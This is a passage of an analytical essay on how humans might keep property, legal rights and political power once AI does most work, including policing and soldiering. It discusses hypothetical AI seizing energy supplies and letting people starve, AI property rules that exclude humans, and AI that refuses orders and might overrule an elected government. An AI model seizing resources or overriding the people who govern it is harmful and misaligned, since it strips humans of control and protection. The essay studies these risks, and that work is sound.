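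This leaves out impatience. If each side values next year's gains 5% less than this year's, ten exchanges a year are worth only 600 in total (30 ÷ 0.05), however long the trade lasts, so attacking is still the better choice. Peace would be worth more than 5,000 only with at least 84 exchanges a year. The argument therefore holds only in a busy economy where people have a great deal to sell.

Whether people would have anything to sell depends partly on what AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it can gain by hiring people for other work, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then seize the power supply and let them starve. Similarly, a company owner who needs land or electricity for data centres might gain more from a town's resources than from its workers.

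People already have the rights to own property and make contracts, so this argument is mainly about whether they would keep those rights. Salib and Goldstein note that foreigners have secure contracts and property in many countries where they can't vote. Few governments ruin them with taxes, because their business is worth having. Workers who lost their political influence might likewise keep their legal rights, as long as someone wanted their work.

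Assadi's argument protects people who own property but do not work, and Salib and Goldstein's protects people who have no property but can do useful work. Neither argument protects people who have no property and whose work nobody wants.

### Rules that leave out the weak

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to hopes like Assadi's. It argues that AI systems might well need property rules among themselves, but those rules need not cover humans. If you see a man take eggs from his hen, you don't conclude that he would steal from you. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds and build a kind of trust that humans couldn't share.

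The reply predicts that if a city's laws gave mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions, humans would soon have nearly all the power. The comparison is less convincing for relations between people. A baby who inherits a company is no better at running it than a mouse would be, but the baby generally keeps it. The adults who enforce inheritance law were once children, and many have children, so they have a reason to protect children's property.

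But people have often excluded others from the protection of the law. For generations, courts in the American South protected slave owners' property rights, including their ownership of other people. Under the nineteenth-century "standard of civilisation", powerful states decided who qualified for protection. Separating AI owners from everyone else would probably be harder, because many families would include both. It would be easier if the owners already lived apart and rarely needed anyone else.

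### Protections and who would enforce them

All the usual protections depend at some point on people who carry out orders or refuse to.

| Protection | Who enforces it now | Who would enforce it without human officials and soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | Judges, and the police and officials who carry out their orders | Whoever controls the government's AI |
| Votes in AI companies | Courts and the companies' staff | Whoever the companies' AI systems obey |
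| Ownership stakes | Courts and public registries | Whoever controls the AI that runs them |
| Personal access to AI | Mostly the company that provides it | That company, or users who run AI on their own computers |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Its developer, through training and testing | The AI itself, until someone retrains it |

Legal rights and elections are the best protections people have now. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as a way for people to limit a government, which loses office if it acts against their wishes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will keep the right to vote and to regulate AI. They may well keep it in law, but a president who loses an election leaves partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying, and machines doing those jobs might keep obeying.

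*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends independent boards with the power to withdraw permission for AI systems, and time limits that automatically shut down systems introduced for an emergency. Automatic shutdown seems stronger, since a government that controlled the police could ignore a board. The shutdown would still need protection from whoever maintained the system.

A country could also keep people in the police, army and civil service even after AI did the work better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks how much efficiency a society should give up to keep people involved in government, for example in running a central bank or distributing benefits. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. That is a good reason to let AI plan hospital budgets but a weaker one to let it replace every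 soldier, because soldiers' ability to disobey helps protect people. Rivalry with other countries would make human armies hard to keep, though less so for Luxembourg or Iceland, which couldn't defeat a great power with either human or AI soldiers.

Voting power over a few AI companies could affect much of the industry. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites 2025 figures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through the developers' APIs. *The Digital Gorilla* suggests giving workers a say in how companies use AI and sharing AI's benefits through cooperatives. In a company with hardly any workers, workers' votes would give few people a say, so customers or citizens would need votes too.

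Formal control of a company can also fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company couldn't operate without its staff. If AI did their work, whoever could give the AI orders would win such a dispute.

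Ownership stakes would replace some of the income that people now earn from work. Norway's fund holds about $300,000 per person, which would yield $9,000 a year at a 3% return. But the Norwegian state owns the fund, so citizens depend on the state to share the money. Shares owned by individuals would be harder to take away, and owning shares in several countries would give a person a little of the safety that Singapore gets from dealing with several powers.

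Some writers doubt that such claims would last. *on owning galaxies* criticises the idea that today's shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. *dos capital* asks why anyone should expect property rights to last even under normal conditions on Earth. This scepticism is strongest about a world with a single all-powerful AI. A small shareholder has a better chance of keeping their claim in a world where many owners need the same courts.

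Personal access to AI would help people notice when they were losing out and act together. Drago and Laine want AI that serves its individual user, and Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a simpler version that tells people when lawmakers are considering something that affects them. Such a system could organise a million objections in an afternoon, but it couldn't make a government act on them, and the government's own AI might be far more capable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that spreading powerful AI widely makes it harder to monitor, so a government would have a real safety reason to restrict it.

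AI trained to refuse unlawful orders is the closest replacement for a soldier who refuses to shoot. One commenter on *on owning galaxies* expects developers to keep telling AI not to break national law and to defer to a company board, which the government will later join. Those instructions would stop an official who ordered an illegal arrest, but they might not stop a government that changed the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Stormtroopers were in the building, and many opposition members were in custody or in hiding. An AI that only followed the law might have accepted nearly everything the government did afterwards.

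The AI would therefore have to refuse to help anyone make themselves impossible to remove, even by steps that looked legal. Such steps are hard to identify, because emergency powers in an epidemic can resemble the start of a dictatorship. An AI that refused too readily would overrule an elected government. It would also refuse only until someone retrained it. A country could require its courts, parliament and an independent agency all to approve any change to the AI that its police and army use. Each would need its own experts and capable AI to check what the change really did.
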